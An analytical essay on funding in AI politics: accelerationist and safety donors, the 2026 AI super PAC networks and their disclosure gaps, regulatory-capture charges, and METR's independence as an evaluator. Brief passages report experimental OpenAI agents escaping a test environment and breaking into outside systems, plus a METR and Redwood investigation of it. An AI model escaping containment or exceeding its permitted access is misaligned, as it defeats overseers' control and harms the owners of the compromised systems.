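A patron usually pays for work without expecting the money back. That describes Tallinn's grants, but very little of the money on the accelerationist side. American law requires an investment adviser such as a16z to act in the interest of the funds it manages, so the partners can't spend Wesleyan's money on spreading e/acc, though they can spend the firm's own income and their private fortunes that way.

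Some people who know the two founders think belief drives them. Ali Ghodsi, the chief executive of Databricks, told Not Boring that they are "tech believers" for whom the return on an investment comes second. Ghodsi is not neutral, since he also credits Horowitz with his company's survival. But Andreessen has been rich since his early twenties, and another billion dollars would barely change his private life or Dustin Moskovitz's.

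Funding something that hurts one's own investments is better evidence of sincerity. Tallinn and Moskovitz have both done this by backing campaigners who want to slow AI down. No equally clear case stands out among the accelerationist investors. The closest may be a16z's grants to open-source developers, whose free software competes with some products sold by companies a16z has invested in, though the grants also helped the firm find a new investment.

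This doesn't show that the accelerationists are insincere. Someone who believes that faster AI will enrich everybody and owns shares in AI companies will rarely have to choose between acting on that belief and protecting those shares. Sincere and cynical accelerationists would therefore make nearly the same investments and oppose the same bills. Safety donors' motives are easier to test because they face that choice more often, while accelerationists may never have faced it.

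Political gifts are the hardest to classify. As with a grant, the donor gets no shares in return, but a favorable law could earn the donor many times the amount given. If a law raised the value of $50 billion of a16z's holdings by 1 percent, a 20 percent carry (the firm's share of the gain) would be $100 million, as much as the whole political network set out to spend.

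## Election spending in 2025 and 2026

Two networks of political committees spent a reported $117 million on the 2026 American elections to influence AI rules. Leading the Future, which a16z's founders back, wants light regulation and a single set of federal rules that overrides state laws. Public First wants stricter safeguards, and its best-known donor is Anthropic. The two networks' only big direct fight was over a Democratic primary in Manhattan.

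### The parts of each network

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, after the Senate rejected a proposal, supported by a16z and OpenAI, to ban state AI laws for ten years. Its founders hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, according to Fortune (2025). Fairshake, whose largest donors included a16z, helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of cryptocurrency, in 2024.

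Leading the Future's main super PAC raises money but buys no election advertising. By mid-October 2026 it had given $47 million to other committees, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. Most of the money went to Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against Big Tech, found in the super PAC's filings that it had also moved $3 million to an offshoot in Florida. Building the Future, a late addition to the network, began advertising in mid-October for candidates who support data centres. The network also has a 501(c)(4) group, Build American AI, which runs issue campaigns against strict AI laws.

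The strategy, also borrowed from Fairshake, was to advertise on the issues that moved voters in each race. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that the advertisements would discuss subjects such as jobs and immigration, even if they did not mention AI.

Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded the Public First network to oppose Leading the Future, a few months after that group was founded. Their 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Public First Action, raises most of the money and funds three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democratic races, Defending Our Values PAC for Republican races, and a bipartisan committee named Public First. The bipartisan committee also takes gifts from individuals and passes most of the money to the other two.

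The Guardrails Alliance is a smaller super PAC that also favours regulation and is separate from both. Two Democratic operatives, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched it in June 2026 with backing from technology workers and labour unions, according to *A tech worker-backed PAC is bringing a $5M knife* (PoweredbyAI, 2026), a repost of a TechCrunch article.

### Where the names disappear

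On 22 August 2025, A16Z Capital Management gave Leading the Future $25 million. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), attributes half of the gift to Marc Andreessen and half to Ben Horowitz. The money may have come from the fees that a16z's investors pay.

Leading the Future passes donors' money to American Mission, and both committees report the transfers. In June 2026 American Mission spent $220,617 on advertising and text messages for Kevin Hern, a Republican running for the Senate in Oklahoma. American Mission's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) lists the payee as Summit Ridge Media Group LLC, whose listed address is a private mailbox in Reno, Nevada. Voters can trace the money from the donors to this company, but they can't see who made the advertisements.

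The Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog, alleged in a May complaint to the FEC that American Mission and Think Big were illegally hiding their real suppliers behind shell companies. Each had sent more than 90 percent of its spending that year, over $10 million in total, to two Delaware corporations registered on the same day, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). By late October the total had passed $30 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Intercept. Hiding suppliers makes it harder to check whether a super PAC shares consultants with a candidate's campaign, a possible sign of illegal coordination.

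Defending Our Values PAC, a super PAC funded by the other camp, also spent $808,341 in support of Hern, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*, a page in a tracker that compiles FEC records. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.) Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group, can keep its donors' names secret. When it passes their money to the super PAC, the PAC's filings show only Public First Action as the source.

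Leading the Future's network also has gaps of this kind. Donors to Build American AI can stay anonymous. Building the Future spent $2.5 million on a Senate race in South Carolina, but Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows no receipts for it through 30 September. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, from Molly White's separate tracker, says Building the Future has the same core backers as the rest of the network.

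### Receipts by donor

The table below shows what each network's super PACs received from outside the network. It excludes interest, as well as transfers between a network's own super PACs, since including those transfers would count the same money twice. The figures run to mid-October 2026 for Leading the Future's main super PAC and to 30 September for Public First's.

| Donor to Leading the Future | $ million | Donor to Public First | $ million |
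|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | 25.0 | Public First Action | 24.3 |
| Ben Horowitz | 25.0 | Peter Lofgren | 1.0 |
| Greg Brockman | 12.5 | Dario Amodei | 1.0 |
| Anna Brockman | 12.5 | Jan Leike | 0.6 |
| Ron Conway | 0.5 | Michael Cohen | 0.5 |
| Joe Lonsdale | 0.25 | Shauna Kravec | 0.5 |
| Perplex AI | 0.1 | Others | 1.8 |
| **Total** | **75.85** | **Total** | **29.7** |

Andreessen and Horowitz supplied 66 percent of Leading the Future's money. Together with OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, they supplied 99 percent.

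Public First Action and the Anthropic researcher Peter Lofgren were the top two sources for Public First's super PACs, supplying 85 percent of their money. But Public First Action only passes on other people's money, so nobody outside the group can tell how much came from the two largest original donors. Lofgren and Amodei, the two largest donors named in the filings, gave 7 percent of the total. Anthropic's staff gave almost four fifths of the money from named individuals. Neither network's super PACs relied on small donors.

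Leading the Future accounts for only part of its backers' political giving. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, puts Andreessen and Horowitz's contributions over the election cycle at $116 million and the Brockmans' at $50 million, with both sums going mainly to Republicans. Leading the Future itself supports candidates of both parties.

### Sums announced and sums filed

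In early 2026, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Its super PACs' filings for 2025 total $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). By April, the announced sum had grown to more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The filed total was then about $76 million.

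Part of the gap is probably money held by nonprofits. NOTUS reported that the announced figure covered affiliated advocacy groups as well as super PACs. The network said it entered 2026 with $70 million in cash, about $20 million more than its super PACs reported. The nonprofits presumably held the difference. Some of the rest may have been promised but not yet given. Fox News' *AI power players pour cash into competitive primaries* described the $125 million as "commitments", and few of these seem to have led to later gifts to the main super PAC, which took in less than $500,000 between the end of March and the middle of October.

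Public First Action's announced total is just as hard to check. The group said on 30 June that it had raised $80 million. Anthropic had given $20 million by then, a quarter of the total, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic announced another $20 million in July. That brought the total to at least $100 million, with at most 40 percent from Anthropic, unless the June figure already counted the July gift as a pledge.

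Anthropic barred Public First Action from using the company's first $20 million to influence federal elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the condition as applying to Anthropic's gifts in general. If so, all of the $24.3 million that the group sent to its super PACs came from other donors, whom the public can't identify.

Even with the condition, Anthropic's gift can help the group spend more on elections. If Anthropic pays for the group's polling and public education, the group can use other donors' money for elections. A 501(c)(4) group also can't make election work its main activity, so a large gift for other purposes raises the amount it can legally spend on elections.

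### Which network is more open

Leading the Future is clearly more open than Public First about who pays for its election advertising. Nearly all of its super PACs' receipts came from named people or companies, while 82 percent of Public First's came through a group that keeps its donors secret. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* called this ironic, because Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. The criticism has some credibility because Transformer is funded by Coefficient, whose donors are on the safety side. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 to the bipartisan super PAC under his own name, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

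Leading the Future has also received money in other ways that separate companies from the donations. The Brockmans give as individuals, so OpenAI can say it is staying out of the midterms. Transformer also reports that Perplexity, an AI search company barred from spending on elections because it is a government contractor, gave $100,000 through a separate entity, Perplex AI.

The difference between the networks shrinks if their nonprofits are included. About $76 million, or 54 percent, of the $140 million that Leading the Future announced has a known source. Public First Action says it raised at least $100 million, of which Anthropic's $40 million, at most 40 percent, has a known source. Both percentages depend on the groups' own fundraising totals. Leading the Future's would be higher if it never received some of the $140 million.

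### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI. When he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, Leading the Future set out to defeat him. According to Transformer's *Think Big*, the group Think Big spent $8.16 million against him, more than five times what it spent on any other candidate.

Public First responded by spending even more. Its Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15.03 million supporting Bores, and super PACs that favour AI safety spent about $19 million in total, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). DREAM NYC, a super PAC outside the Public First network, had such close ties to Bores's campaign that a watchdog raised concerns about possible illegal coordination, Transformer reported.

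Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Democrat, on 23 June. Lasher won 39 percent of the vote, Bores came second, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was a distant third. Lasher had been the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, had put $10 million into supporting him. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech he told the two big AI companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you", and he promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores.

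Leading the Future therefore got the defeat it wanted for Bores but did not stop his policies. It can't take clear credit for that defeat, since Lasher was already ahead and had a billionaire's support. Public First spent more on Bores than Sam Bankman-Fried's super PAC had spent on Carrick Flynn, who also lost, in 2022. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue.

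The $8 million is easier to understand if it was meant to influence other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to them. Leading the Future was warning them that anyone who pushes AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target. Public First, which spent almost twice as much, was assuring them that they would have help. A legislator who watched the race could reasonably have drawn either lesson.

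### Two donors pull back

Leading the Future also lost some support because of the race. Many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores, and in September 2026 Greg Brockman dropped a planned gift of $25 million, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. He and Anna had already given that amount in 2025. The cancelled gift would have increased the super PACs' total reported receipts by a third.

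Ron Conway, a venture investor and the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in mid-October. His spokesperson said he would not give again, and he started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats. His $500,000 was less than 1 percent of the network's money, so his departure hurt its claim to be bipartisan much more than its budget. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

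Public First's organisers said the attacks on candidates who favour regulation had helped them raise money. This is their own account, but Cohen gave Transformer a similar reason for his gift, saying he was concerned about the AI industry's political spending and wanted to counteract as much of it as he could.

### The general election

Both networks spent most of their money in the primaries. Sledge found that by late October they had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $27 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. It then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left.

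Bloomberg's tally after the election was as follows.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | at least $54 million | over $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41 | 10 |
| Win rate | 85% | 59% |

The tally left two of Leading the Future's races undecided, including Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi, so its final count could be as high as 43. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote much of California's AI legislation, was ahead but not yet declared the winner when TechCrunch published its account. Bloomberg later listed him among the winners. Public First had sent $3 million to a committee supporting him.

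The spending totals are much larger than the amounts that can be matched to candidates. White's tracker lists $37.3 million of federal election spending by Leading the Future across 50 races. Public First puts its own total at $63 million, while its two party arms had reported $26.4 million. Some of the remainder went to state races and other committees, and some probably paid for issue campaigns and staff.

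Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million, their most in any contested general election race, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, which Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Two other Republicans the network backed, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, also lost. The Guardrails Alliance had spent more than $1 million against Flint, and a similar amount against Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who lost his seat, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

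Public First had planned to spend in 50 to 60 races, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, but backed only 17 congressional candidates. Its party arms spent 57 percent of their federal candidate money on Bores. Its winning candidates included Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who narrowly survived a primary after the network spent $1.6 million on her, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law.

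### What the win rates can't show

A network can raise its win rate by choosing candidates who were already going to win. Suppose each of Leading the Future's 48 candidates had an 85 percent chance of winning without its help. About 41 would have won anyway. If the money raised each candidate's chance by five percentage points, the expected number of winners would rise to only about 43. Luck often moves a total like this by two or three, so an effect of that size would be impossible to see in the results.

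Public First's lower win rate is equally uninformative. If each of its 17 candidates had an even chance without its help, eight or nine would be expected to win, so ten wins could easily be luck. The defeats of Graham, Flint and Buckhout are also weak evidence, because Democrats did well across the country and might have beaten them regardless of the AI industry's spending.

Most of the candidates that AI super PACs support are incumbents, Kovacevich told Rogelberg, and incumbents usually win. A network that supports a safe incumbent may still hope for something in return, such as a meeting or a sympathetic hearing. Finding out whether it got anything would require comparing how the winners behave in office with how they would have behaved without its support.

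The early signs for Leading the Future are mixed. It spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received $1.1 million in support, called for federal "guardrails" on AI. Jimmy Panetta of California, who received about $600,000, spoke of preserving American innovation and competitiveness, which is closer to what the network wants. Foushee has promised to regulate chatbots, as Public First would hope, but she already co-chaired the House Democrats' commission on AI.

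Leading the Future also has an easier task than its rival, Public First. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block it. Public First has to help build a majority in the House and find those 60 votes in the Senate, and the president can still veto the bill. But the federal standard that Leading the Future says it wants would face the same obstacles, and without one, the state laws it dislikes stay in force.

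Fear of a hostile super PAC could also stop a legislator from introducing a bill, an effect that wouldn't show up in election results. Alex Jacquez, of the progressive advocacy group Groundwork Collective, doubts this fear will last. He told Bloomberg that members of Congress will be much more frightened of going against voters on AI than of the industry's money.

### Fairshake and Musk

Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the 2026 elections, nearly four times as much as the two AI networks combined. He owns a large stake in an AI developer, but his spending was not limited to AI or any other single issue. About half of it supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race.

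Fairshake is a closer comparison, since it also exists to win favourable rules for one industry. It spent $166 million in 2026, about three times as much as Leading the Future. Its reputation rests on the 2024 elections, when it spent about $200 million, and on the major law Congress later passed on stablecoins, digital coins designed to hold a steady value. That law made Fairshake's approach attractive to AI investors. But Fairshake had also supported many likely winners, so its win rate is no better a guide to its influence. Its most famous victory was the 2024 defeat of Sherrod Brown in Ohio, who won a Senate seat there again in November 2026.

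## The charge that billionaires captured AI safety policy

Besides spending on elections, the safety donors pay many of the people who advise politicians, including congressional staff, think-tank researchers and testers of AI models, as well as journalists who cover AI. Critics of the donors say that policymakers in Washington now mistake the fears of a few billionaires for neutral expertise, and that the billionaires profit as a result.

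### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle published the model behind this charge in 1983, using the example of bans on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists campaigned for the bans because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also wanted the bans, which closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups never had to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a moral argument to use in public, and the bootleggers could quietly reward politicians who accepted it.

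The bootleggers cared more than the Baptists about the form of the law. A Sunday ban stopped legal shops from selling but did little to stop drinking. Tougher policing of illegal sellers would also have served the Baptists' cause, but it would have ruined the bootleggers. Such a coalition should therefore tend to settle on the version of a rule that makes money for someone, even when another version would do more good.

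Andreessen (2023) applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" model to AI in an essay that dismissed the fear of killer software as something out of the movies. According to SiliconANGLE's (2023) summary, his Baptists were people who spread a moral panic about AI, and his bootleggers were those who took advantage of it. The bootleggers he had in mind were chief executives who would profit if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source rivals. He was also suspicious of people paid to warn about AI, and he thought that the bootleggers usually win.

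The most persuasive version of the charge against the safety donors describes a feedback loop. A few rich people pay for most AI safety work, and some of them, or charities close to them, hold shares in Anthropic. They fund researchers who sincerely fear advanced AI. These researchers advise legislators and test models, while journalists on related grants report their warnings. Legislators respond with rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Anthropic's shares then rise, giving the donors more money to fund the same work.

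The charge could be true even if nobody lied or took orders, which makes it hard to refute but also hard to prove. Payments usually leave a record, but it is much harder to show that a payment changed what the recipient said, that the recipient's advice changed a law, or that the law made the donor richer.

### Fellows in Congress

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), Politico traced money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to the offices where senators were drafting AI laws. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government and think tanks. By October 2023 the programme was paying more than a dozen AI fellows. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main partners on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow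 working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing companies that work on advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

These payments were legal. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of such fellows, and other groups, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also fund fellows in Congress. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, still saw a conflict of interest, because the funder had ties to AI companies and fellows could help write laws on subjects where it had policy goals.

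Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made two complaints that are partly in tension. She feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and invasions of privacy, and so spare AI companies some unwelcome rules. She also feared that Congress would adopt licensing requirements that only a few companies could meet, which would entrench their lead. Congress could make both mistakes at once, but if it were too distracted to regulate AI at all, it wouldn't adopt licensing.

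Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that rules for the most advanced models put special costs on rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and so help smaller ones. That is true for a start-up that never trains a giant model, but one that hopes to catch up with OpenAI would face the same costs with far less money. The companies disagreed about licensing, which critics said would enrich the safety donors. OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, but Jack Clark, a founder of Anthropic, the company closest to those donors, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

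Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that the fellowship does not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk, or steer fellows to particular offices. His denial is only partly convincing. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The same document welcomed ideological diversity and required no single worldview, but a programme that advertises for people with certain interests has less need to screen them afterwards. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

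The closest connection Politico found between funding and a policy proposal was at RAND, a large research organisation. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI. That month Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist and well-known effective altruist, emailed a detailed licensing plan to people at another philanthropic network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, and asked the recipients not to post it on the public internet. RAND's spokesman said the plan was not final and that strict rules stop any funder from influencing RAND's analysis. The timing looks bad, but Alstott may well have favoured licensing before the grant, and Open Philanthropy may have funded RAND because people there already shared its concerns.

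Some of the money in these stories came from taxpayers rather than Moskovitz. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. When Buchanan, a CSET project director, joined the Biden administration to work on AI policy, Georgetown kept paying his salary. But the federal government reimbursed the university every month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

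Congress never passed the licensing plan. Politico's later report *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta, with help from Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Representative Ted Lieu, who had declared himself "freaked out" by advanced AI in 2023, by then wanted to know exactly what threat a law would stop. In July 2026 he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems. Lieu is only one legislator, but his views changed with the news more than with the grants, which kept growing throughout.

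### Sacks against Anthropic

David Sacks, a venture investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, directed the charge at a company, Anthropic, rather than a foundation. In October 2025, just after Clark published an essay comparing AI to something that people grow and do not fully understand, Sacks accused him of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, drew on long experience of corporate claims and judged that Clark's and Dario Amodei's fears were sincere.

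Albergotti is probably right about sincerity, but the same person can be both a Baptist and a bootlegger, believing in a rule and also profiting from it. The rules that Anthropic supports are better evidence. A company following Stigler's theory would want regulation that keeps newcomers out. Anthropic has mostly asked for mild rules, and many safety advocates criticize it for that. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the EA Forum, accuses the company of trying to weaken or kill strong provisions in two state bills, California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act.

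Even mild rules can help a company of Anthropic's size, because it can afford to comply more easily than a start-up can. Anthropic also supports controls on exporting advanced chips to China, which hold back Chinese competitors. But it gives up revenue by refusing to sell to companies based there.

Amodei lists that refusal among several decisions he considers costly, including a delay in releasing the company's Mythos model. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that they were very costly, but thinks that in several cases other considerations compelled the decision. Amodei also said that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for every decision on his list. If supporting a rule counts as capture and opposing one counts as self-interest, nothing Anthropic does could count against Sacks's theory. To prove a concealed strategy, Sacks would need more specific evidence, such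 as an internal memo or Anthropic's support for a rule that excluded rivals without making AI safer.

### METR and its funders

The charge reached its largest audience in September 2026. Amodei had proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and suggested METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, as one evaluator. Two days later Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, posted that Anthropic had built "a regulatory capture machine that cannot be turned off". The post had nearly 5 million views when Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* covered it without checking whether its claims were true.

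Bass (2026) argued that Moskovitz had put his Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, which Bass described as by far the largest funder of METR's whole field. If Anthropic failed, he reasoned, METR's funders would fail too, so METR could not risk harming the company. He concluded that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll".

That conclusion is wrong. METR says on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of their employees. The rule on employees used to be looser. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it was open to gifts from employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. The stricter rule prevents METR from taking the most worrying future source of pressure, the billions that Anthropic's staff have pledged to charity.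 The research group Epoch AI has no such ban. Most of its money comes from grants and donations, but it also receives funding from AI companies such as Google, according to its *Support us*.

Bass also overstated what would happen if Anthropic failed. Protos reports a Forbes estimate that the couple donated at most 0.8 percent of Anthropic, which would have been worth over $7 billion in May 2026. Moskovitz has said the shares are "entirely in our foundation". Good Ventures' latest available tax filing lists $10.1 billion of assets and doesn't mention Anthropic by name. If Good Ventures owns the shares on top of those assets, they would make up about 43 percent of the foundation at Bass's own figure of $7.7 billion, not the majority he described, though they would have been slightly over half at Anthropic's listing price in November. Without them, Good Ventures would still have around $10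 billion. The couple had been funding AI safety for about six years before Anthropic existed.

The payments from Good Ventures to METR are less direct than Bass suggested. METR's partial list of supporters doesn't include Good Ventures or Coefficient. It includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute. METR's first large grant, about $17 million, came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). That money was part of $38 million for Canary, a joint project with RAND to test AI systems for dangerous abilities.

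Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, found a possible route for Coefficient's money to reach METR through RAND. METR recently received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient had funded. A grant record copied in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* shows that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10 million for Canary in September 2025. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would go to METR, but admits to having no proof. The matching sums make the suspicion reasonable, but RAND and METR were already partners on Canary, so RAND had an ordinary reason to share money with METR.

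Jaan Tallinn is a better documented link than Moskovitz. METR acknowledges support recommended by Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Tallinn owns about 1 percent of Anthropic. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* puts the fund's 2025 award at $548,000, most of it a matching pledge, although the site's automatic check only partly confirmed the entry. METR could lose Tallinn's money without much trouble, since the award is less than 1 percent of the $71 million in commitments METR raised in six months of 2026.

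AI companies also give METR free tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models. Gyges thinks these tokens are worth millions of dollars. METR uses some of them for official evaluations, which it couldn't do without access to the models. But it also uses them for other research, and a company that provides tokens for that is subsidising its own examiner.

### Friends as auditors

Gyges's more serious objection is about personal ties rather than money. An accountant can't audit a company run by close friends or former housemates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Joe Benton recently joined METR from Anthropic, according to Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*. Holden Karnofsky was once an unpaid adviser to METR, which disclosed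 that he had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Daniela Amodei (METR's *Holden Karnofsky*). The EA Forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* points out that her brother Dario used to share a house with Karnofsky and with Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre where METR began.

METR also has much less power than a regulator. In October 2026 six of its employees began working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The agreement lasts eight weeks. Gyges notes that METR told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and that Anthropic can ask METR to leave. Amodei had compared such evaluators to the supervisors whom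 banking regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for the government and banks can't remove them.

These facts are a stronger argument against relying on METR than anything in Bass's account of its funding. They don't show that METR has softened a finding, and few people outside the field know enough to do its work. But a law that accepted METR's approval as proof of safety would rely on a small group of acquaintances, and accountants with similar ties to a company would not be allowed to audit it.

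Anthropic has a more conventional conflict of interest with Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm to embed evaluators but says pooled or government funding would be better. Bass's payroll charge fits Accenture much better than it fits METR, though Accenture has many other clients and could survive losing Anthropic.

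### Journalists and advocates

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism supports journalists whose work appears in outlets such as The Verge and Time. Protos found two Coefficient grants to it totaling $3.7 million. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but says donors have no control over its reporting. Bass calls the articles "AI Doom" and treats them as advertising for Anthropic.

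An editor at The Verge or Time can reject a bad story no matter who paid the reporter, which limits a donor's control over coverage. The grants can still change what the public reads. If a newsroom can have a reporter on AI risk at little cost but must pay full price for one on housing, it will probably publish more about AI risk. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, a newsletter funded mainly by Coefficient. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* bars accepting payment from companies for coverage and keeps reporters with significant conflicts, such as a spouse at an AI company, from directly covering that company. These rules are sensible safeguards against influence from AI companies, but they leave the newsletter dependent on Coefficient's money.

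The Stanford Review has made the broadest claim of coordination, arguing that effective altruists planned a series of events in the summer of 2026 to win support for a slowdown. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had escaped. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to help slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards, provided organisational support for the letter. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page investigation of the escape on 26 August. Jacob Coxon then resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and on 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown.

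Some of this was certainly organised. Encode and Guidelight helped with the letter, and the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation, so he must have spoken to the paper in advance, as people who resign in protest often do. The Stanford Review's other evidence consists largely of old forum accounts, former jobs, marriages and shared donors. The Review also describes Public First as primarily funded by Anthropic, although Anthropic supplied at most 40 percent of the money that Public First Action says it raised. The events began with an embarrassing disclosure by OpenAI, which had no obvious reason to help a campaign against itself. People who share a worry would react to such an incident at about the same time even without a plan.

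The table separates what the public record supports from what the critics infer.

| Recipient | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows | The fellows moved senators towards licensing |
| METR | Tallinn's fund supports it, and AI companies give it tokens | METR protects Anthropic to keep its funding |
| Tarbell | Coefficient gave it $3.7 million | Its journalists exaggerate risks for Anthropic's benefit |
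| Encode AI | Tallinn's fund and the Future of Life Institute support it | It helped plan the events of summer 2026 as one campaign |

Totals can also mislead. The Bull Moose Project, a campaign group, says in *The $43 Billion Machine* that this donor class has spent $5.9 billion and publicly committed another $37.8 billion. The $37.8 billion equals the early 2026 value of the shares that Anthropic's founders had promised to charity. Those promises are neither binding nor limited to AI safety, so it makes little sense to count the whole sum as money for controlling AI policy.

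### Grantees who acted against a patron's interest

The safety donors do not appear to control their grantees, which would otherwise avoid criticism that could harm Anthropic and the value of its shares. METR has criticised the company several times. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR replied in May, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that it did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported that conclusion. It later published an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to change the public version of the report accordingly (METR 2026).

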